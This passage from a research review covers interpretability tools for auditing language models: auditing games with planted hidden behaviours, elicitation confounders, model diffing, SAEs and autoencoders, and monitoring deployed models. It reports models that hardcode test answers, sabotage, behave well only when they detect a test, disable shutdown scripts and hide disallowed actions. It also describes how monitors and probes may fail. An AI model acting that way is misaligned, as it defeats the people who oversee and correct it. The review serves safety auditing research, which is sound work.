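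The simplest explanation is that agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never called it. The plain version led to success in only about 15% of runs for the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document models.

Tools can also distract auditors. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

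Finally, an agent may see the right evidence and not know what it means. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE produced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for hardcoding. The feature was legible, but they still had to guess which of many possible faults it pointed to. A judge who already knows the answer doesn't have to guess, so a test that uses such a judge can overstate how much a tool would help an auditor.

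The gap may be partly due to the agent, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by current standards. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of unscaffolded tools.

The scoring is also generous, since an auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor has to decide whether there is a problem at all. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a person and an auditing agent work together to examine five models. The pair identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But five models is a small sample, and the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

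### Reading the internals or just asking

If an auditor could have learned a model's secret by asking the model, finding it with a white-box tool does not show that reading the internals helped. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder and design an experiment to remove it.

Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each model sees ten facts about a car, a film or a safety decision, and its rule depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might agree to violate a policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to give their true rule as the reason for an answer. Another third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

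An auditing agent receives the model's answers to ten inputs and the output of at most one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 works out a rule from this, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs.

Let D be the ten questions and answers, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the given information, then

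0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I measures, in nats, how much W adds to what the other information already reveals about Y. If the tool only repeats what the model would say when asked, I is zero and an ideal predictor gains nothing from the tool. For an ideal predictor to gain five percentage points, I must be at least 0.005 nats. A real agent, however, can benefit from seeing the same information in a clearer form, or do worse because a tool distracts it, as in AuditBench.

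The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way.

| Information added | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
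| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model works best when its explanation is truthful. When the explanation is false or missing, only the gradient methods help. These are the gradient itself, which estimates how much a small change in each fact would change the answer, and relevance patching, which refines that estimate. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which uses transcoders) made no clear difference in those cases.

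The gradient methods look stronger when agents are scored only on naming the right facts. For models without explanations, agents scored 78 out of 100 with relevance patching, 63 with SAE features and 62 with no tool, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included facts. The agent must also work out the thresholds. With four facts in the rule, every method's accuracy fell to between 57% and 61%.

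To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues measured what made each method's scores for the facts vary. For relevance patching, whether a fact was in the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation. For the logit lens, it accounted for only 2%, while which fact was being scored accounted for 47%. The logit lens therefore mostly shows that the model has read the word "colour", which doesn't help an auditor find the rule. For SAE features, the rule accounted for at most 2%. However, that test counted only features whose descriptions mentioned the fact, so it would have missed a feature that tracked the rule under another label.

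One comparison in the paper makes the white-box gains look smaller. A simple program took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers, without using the model's internals or a language model. It predicted 77.1% of decisions for models with no explanation and 78.5% for models with false explanations, where it nearly matched relevance patching. The program was given the form of the rule, which an auditor would not be, but its accuracy shows that the agents could have learned more from the ten answers.

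Pando is also a favourable case for gradients because its ten facts are written out and labelled, so a score for each one is what the auditor needs. A vaguer behaviour like flattery may have no obvious list of inputs to score.

### Natural language autoencoders in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the reward-model game to test NLAs. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it lacked information about the original paper. They trained an NLA and an SAE for the target on general text that excluded the documents about the Oxford study.

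According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA found the root cause 12–15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found a description of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it showed the symptoms but not the link between them. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any configuration.

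NLAs also helped agents who could search all of the training data. But agents who could search only the pretraining text did well without an NLA, and better than those with all of the data. The agents tended to assume that the fault came from later training, so when they had that data they mostly searched it, although the documents about the study were in the pretraining text. NLAs helped to explain the odd behaviours but didn't significantly increase the number that agents found.

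The NLA's placement gave it an advantage that an auditor might lack. The researchers put it just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and would have to train several NLAs or risk picking a layer that misses the behaviour.

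The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. It could have detected chocolate in an activation and filled in the rest from those weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as the training drawing out what the target had already learned. This is a version of the elicitation confounder, since the NLA may be a way of questioning a copy of the model that no longer hides what it learned. The result is still useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the activation contained the whole explanation. Starting the verbalizer from a copy of Haiku 3.5 without the special training would help show how much of the explanation came from the activation.

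### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspect training can also study just what that training changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests two ways of doing this on AuditBench.

The white-box method starts from the difference between a weight matrix after training and the same matrix before it. Any such difference is a sum of simple parts,

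ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each part responds to one input direction v and writes along one output direction u, and the strengths σ run from largest to smallest. The method keeps only the first part. If the strengths were 9, 2 and 1, for example, that part would contain 81/86, or 94%, of the squared size of the change. The idea is that the planted behaviour will dominate what remains.

The black-box method compares the trained model's scores for each possible next token with the earlier model's and exaggerates the difference. Suppose the trained model scores "Russia" at 2 and "France" at 4, while the earlier model scores them at 0 and 4. Adding twice the difference to the trained model's scores gives 6 and 4, so "Russia" now scores higher. The method can therefore reveal a word that training made slightly more likely but that would seldom appear in normal use. It also worked when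 a model with a safety prompt took the place of the earlier model.

The white-box method did substantially better than earlier methods on document models but hardly better than the baseline on transcript models. The black-box method did as well, so access to the internals again gave no clear advantage. AuditBench also suits this approach unusually well. Its behaviours come from low-rank adapters, which change each matrix in only a few directions, and most of the difference between the two models concerns the planted behaviour. The difference between a commercial model and its base version would include everything the model learned in later training.

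### Why the studies disagree about SAEs

In 2025 an SAE helped agents win the auditing game, but SAEs helped little in AuditBench, Pando and the NLA experiment. The most likely explanation is their training data, since an SAE can hardly contain a clean feature for something absent from that data. Only the successful SAE was trained on documents about the planted behaviour. AuditBench and Pando used public SAEs made before the planted behaviours existed.

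A developer auditing its own model could train an SAE on the model's full training data, but it could also search that data directly, which was enough in the pretraining-only condition of the NLA experiment. SAEs would be more valuable where a search fails, which Anthropic points out might happen if the harmful data is extremely rare or if no specific data is responsible. But an SAE is also least likely to have learned the feature in those cases.

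The difficulty of the target matters as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51% of the time on AuditBench's easiest type of model and 22% on its hardest. Testing only the easiest type would have suggested that white-box tools help.

The studies also measure different goals. AuditBench and the NLA experiment measure usefulness, which depends on the agent as well as the tool. Pando comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because the researchers know the rule each model learned and can check whether a tool's scores reflect it. Its gradient scores are faithful in this respect, but they aren't a decomposition, because they rank inputs rather than split activations into parts. The SAE features on the chocolate and programming models were legible, and probably accurate about what they described, but they didn't show the auditor what was wrong.

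### Planted and natural behaviours

All of the hidden behaviours in these games came from deliberate training, usually brief and on a narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others showing that such training leaves clear traces in a small part of the network, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary significantly with how the target was trained, and that nobody knows whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

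The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a developer's ordinary model has probably had no training against confessing a particular fault, so simple questions might reveal more than they do in AuditBench. An NLA did help explain a natural fault, Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, though the researchers had already noticed the behaviour and only needed to find the cause.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that trains 3–25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, and the paper also applies it to natural hidden behaviours in open models. Training too many parameters removes the difference, because any model can then learn the behaviour from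 scratch. The method can only test for a behaviour the auditor already suspects, so the auditor needs another tool to find candidates.

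## Which goal should govern a tool built for safety auditing?

An auditing game scores a tool by whether it helps someone find a planted behaviour. A real audit has no such score, so the people who build its tools must decide which goal comes first when faithfulness, legibility, usefulness and stability conflict, and researchers have argued for each of the four.

### Usefulness first

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that researchers should judge interpretability tools by what people can do with them. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by the Pareto front between reconstruction and sparsity. It now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody could say what a slightly smaller reconstruction error would let them do.

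Their alternative starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future models. Researchers can't study those models yet, so they pick a proxy task they can measure today, such as an auditing game. A proxy is good if success at it would convince you that you were closer to the North Star. The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, including black-box ones.

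Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user:

v = h(test) − h(real user).

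They then steered the model with h − αv, where α sets the strength, to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple method, and the researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model.

A white-box tool largely repaired an evaluation that had stopped working, which is a good argument for usefulness. But interpreting the 8% also requires some faithfulness, because its meaning depends on what v contains. If v also involves concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it might directly cause bad behaviour that Sonnet would never have shown otherwise. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but calls it an important confounder. They also report that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. An auditor therefore has to choose the direction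 by how well it suppresses awareness of the test. Choosing the one that produces the most misbehaviour would make the final number meaningless.

### When a proxy stops tracking safety

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it. Nanda's team raises this objection too. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss real strategic deception. The team replies that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their proxies, by asking what each one would miss and testing it on different data, and change any proxy that no longer tracks the North Star.

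That is sensible advice, but researchers can only notice the drift if they have evidence about the North Star that doesn't come from the proxy. Evidence about awareness of tests may turn up when people use the released model, but evidence of a hidden goal in a very capable model may turn up too late. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

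Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the objection more precise in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real target. In their view, the SAE probes' poor performance on new kinds of data was predictable because the training data had not determined which features should generalise.

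The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues from the opposite side that white-box research takes more effort than black-box research but has to beat it on the same metric. As a result, it argues, the work that survives is whatever improved the metric, even if nobody learned anything about the model from it. The post recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

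This choice seems too stark, because a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can try to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving. The objection is stronger for basic research that has no testable benefit yet, and Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should continue doing such research. But an auditor who must assess a model before its release cannot wait for that research to produce results.

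### Faithfulness first

An auditor who believes a convincing but false explanation of a model's behaviour may stop investigating or tell the developer to fix the wrong thing, whereas an auditor with no explanation knows there is more work to do. Jacovi and Goldberg's concern about plausible but unfaithful explanations is especially important here because an audit can end in a decision to release the model.

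Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose that an interpretation should be falsifiable (some test could prove it wrong), reproducible (it holds up across runs and small changes) and predictive (we can use it to anticipate what the model will do in new conditions).

Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to give the doctor a gender and chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that drives the masculine form could mean "this person is a doctor", which would be a bias, or "this person is male", which would not. Both readings fit all the training data, and repeating the analysis would not distinguish them. Testing the model on a sentence about a male nurse would, because the neuron should be active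 only if it means "male".

Lee and colleagues rated four common families of methods (SAEs, probes, concept bottleneck models and attention maps) using their own judgment rather than measurements, and concluded that none meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility and probes pass, but both get a "maybe" on the other two standards.

Joshi and colleagues ask what each kind of evidence entitles someone to conclude. They use the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, with refusal as the example:

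| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | The layer contains information about refusal | The model computes refusal there |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The activations affect refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
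| On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have prevented that failure | The same change would work on other prompts |

An automatic description of an SAE feature is evidence of the first kind, because it only predicts when the feature is active. Steering is evidence of the second kind. After an incident, auditors often want the third kind, such as evidence of whether the model would still have deleted a file if it had not believed it was in a test. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An auditor has an advantage over a doctor or a historian, because the auditor can run the model again on the same prompt with one thing changed. But it is hard to know whether the change removed only the belief.

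Evidence of the second kind can also mislead an auditor about what is necessary. A model might sabotage code whenever component A or component B is active. Turning on A produces sabotage, so A is sufficient, but turning off A changes nothing if B is also active. A developer who removed A and tested the model only on prompts where B was inactive would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad research, since a word like "encodes" may or may not imply causation.

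The argument against making faithfulness the only goal is that an accurate tool may not help. In AuditBench, agents given SAE features that were probably accurate still had to guess what was wrong. Steering Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, worked without anything close to a full account of the model.

### Agreement between auditors

If two auditors examine the same model and report different problems, a regulator has little reason to trust either. In Anthropic's original auditing game, three of the four teams found the same hidden objective, which is much more convincing than if only one had. Song and colleagues argue for consistent features partly because other people should be able to replicate a finding.

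Auditors need to agree on their findings, but not necessarily on how to divide the network into parts. Two SAEs can share fewer than half of their features and still lead people to the same hidden behaviour. Agreement is also weaker evidence when everyone uses the same tool. If a tool supports a false hypothesis one time in ten, two such tools with independent errors will both support it one time in a hundred, but two auditors who share a single SAE could both be misled one time in ten. Requiring everyone to use one standard SAE would therefore increase agreement but make it less informative.

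### Explaining findings to outsiders

A developer who delays a release because of an audit has to persuade people who will never look at the model's activations. Nanda imagines catching a model that has put a serious security hole in important monitoring code. The model might be malicious or just confused. He doesn't expect a proper response unless someone can make a rigorous case about what happened, why, and whether anyone should care.

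This is a good reason to make the argument legible, but it doesn't require every part of the tool to be legible. Readers don't need a description of the direction v in words to understand that Sonnet misbehaved more when it was less able to notice tests. Outsiders are also the least able to tell when a clear argument is wrong.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic a year after Google DeepMind's announcement. His team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It monitors models for misalignment that they do not put into words and looks for the root causes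 of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason Lindsey gives is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in the future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and they have to explain the causes in terms the public can follow.

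Translating internal activity into text is proving easier than decomposing a network completely, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on such tools. Its researchers are also working on ways to read single concepts from a model's middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on one of these, the J++ lens. An earlier version averaged over many token positions with equal weight, although some contributed mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, learns to ignore those that give poor results, and then filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version.

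Two of the leading teams now put usefulness ahead of complete decomposition. They differ somewhat in method, since Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. He also does not think tools that translate activations into text are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. That reservation is largely about faithfulness, which suggests that faithfulness still matters when usefulness comes first.

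### Proposing hypotheses

The four positions conflict less once we ask what the tool is for. An audit includes several jobs, and each requires a minimum standard on a different goal. A sensible rule is to choose the most useful tool that meets the minimum for the job.

When auditors don't know what is wrong, they need a tool that points them to the real problem in words they can act on. Usefulness should govern here, and some legibility is essential, but the tool can often be wrong if its mistakes are easy to discover. Nanda thinks SAEs are good for this kind of work.

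How many mistakes are too many depends on the cost of checking. The following numbers are invented. A legible tool takes 4 hours to run and read, and produces 40 leads, of which one is the real problem. A more faithful tool takes an expert 58 hours to interpret but produces only 4 leads, again including the real one. The auditor doesn't know how many problems there are, so she checks every lead, at a cost of c hours each. The total costs are

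legible tool: 4 + 40c

faithful tool: 58 + 4c.

They are equal when 36c = 54, or c = 1.5 hours.

| Hours to check one lead | Legible tool | Faithful tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 324 | 90 |

The legible tool takes much less work overall if auditors can check a lead by asking the model a few questions, even though 39 of its 40 leads are false. If each check requires a day of experiments, the faithful tool takes less work.

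This assumes that both tools always include the real problem. Suppose instead that the legible tool includes it 90% of the time and the faithful one 60% of the time, and that missing it does as much harm as M hours of wasted work. At 8 hours per check, the expected loss is 324 + 0.1M hours for the legible tool and 90 + 0.4M hours for the faithful one, so the legible tool is better when M is above 780. For a problem that could do serious damage, a long list with many false leads can be worth checking even when each check is slow.

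False leads may do harm beyond the time it takes to check them. Agents in AuditBench sometimes followed a tool's suggestions instead of asking better questions of their own. Filtering, as in the J++ lens, can shorten the list of leads without making it harder to read, as long as it doesn't remove the real one. Better automated agents would also make each lead easier to check, which would favour tools that suggest more leads.

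### Confirming a hypothesis

Once the auditor has a hypothesis, faithfulness matters most, because people will act on the answer. The hypothesis should make a prediction that could prove false. Nanda's team adds that the test should not depend entirely on interpretability concepts. If a direction made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail, that is stronger evidence than an SAE feature that affects the output and has examples that seem to be about tests.

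The faithful evidence does not have to come from a white-box tool. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it worked through a list of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. If so, making the priority clear should end the behaviour. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

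The prediction could easily have failed, and anyone can understand the result. But it did not settle the question for every model, because another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction. This simple method may work less often as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Stability also matters when an auditor is confirming a hypothesis, mainly because instability is a warning. If an explanation disappears when someone retrains the SAE, the auditor should look for support elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues divided the work this way, using NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to check them.

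### Arguing that a behaviour is absent

Showing that a model has no hidden behaviour of some kind is much harder than showing that it has one, which a few accurate observations can do. The main goal is again faithfulness, but here the tool must leave out nothing important, because no number of accurate observations about other things can rule the behaviour out.

Let p be the auditor's initial probability that the behaviour is present, and s the chance that the tool would reveal it if it were. If the tool never raises a false alarm, then after a search that finds nothing the probability is

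p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If p is 20% and s is 15%, about the best rate for agents with an NLA and no training data, a clean result lowers the probability only to 17.5%. If s is 58%, the success rate of AuditBench's best tool, the probability falls to 9.5%, and if s is 90%, it falls to 2.4%. The first two values of s were measured on planted behaviours, so they may not apply to natural ones.

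Current decompositions give little reason to assume s is high, since part of an SAE's reconstruction error is information the SAE has missed. Nanda's team suspects that networks have some clear structure, which present tools can find, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Ignoring the tail is reasonable when explaining a known behaviour, but not when trying to rule one out, because a rare trigger could be in the tail. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

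Auditors could therefore report which behaviours they looked for, which tools they used, and how often those tools find planted examples of the same kind, but they could not honestly claim that the model has no hidden goals.

### Monitoring a deployed model

A monitor has to work on every conversation, long after the auditors have finished. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes what monitoring should catch, including mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. An alert can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

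Usefulness should govern a monitor, measured by how many real problems it catches at a rate of false alarms that people can handle. Suppose ten conversations in a million involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest produces about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. A linear probe can monitor conversations with little compute. Legibility becomes important only when a person has to decide what to do about an alert, so a developer could run a probe on every conversation and use a slower tool that writes explanations on the small share it flags.

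Monitoring also needs stability across model versions, which SAE studies rarely measure. A monitor built for one version of a model may fail on the next, so developers have to test it again after each update. The danger from Goodhart's law is also greatest in monitoring, because a monitor produces a continuous score that developers might be tempted to train against. If they did, alerts might fall only because the model had become harder to read.
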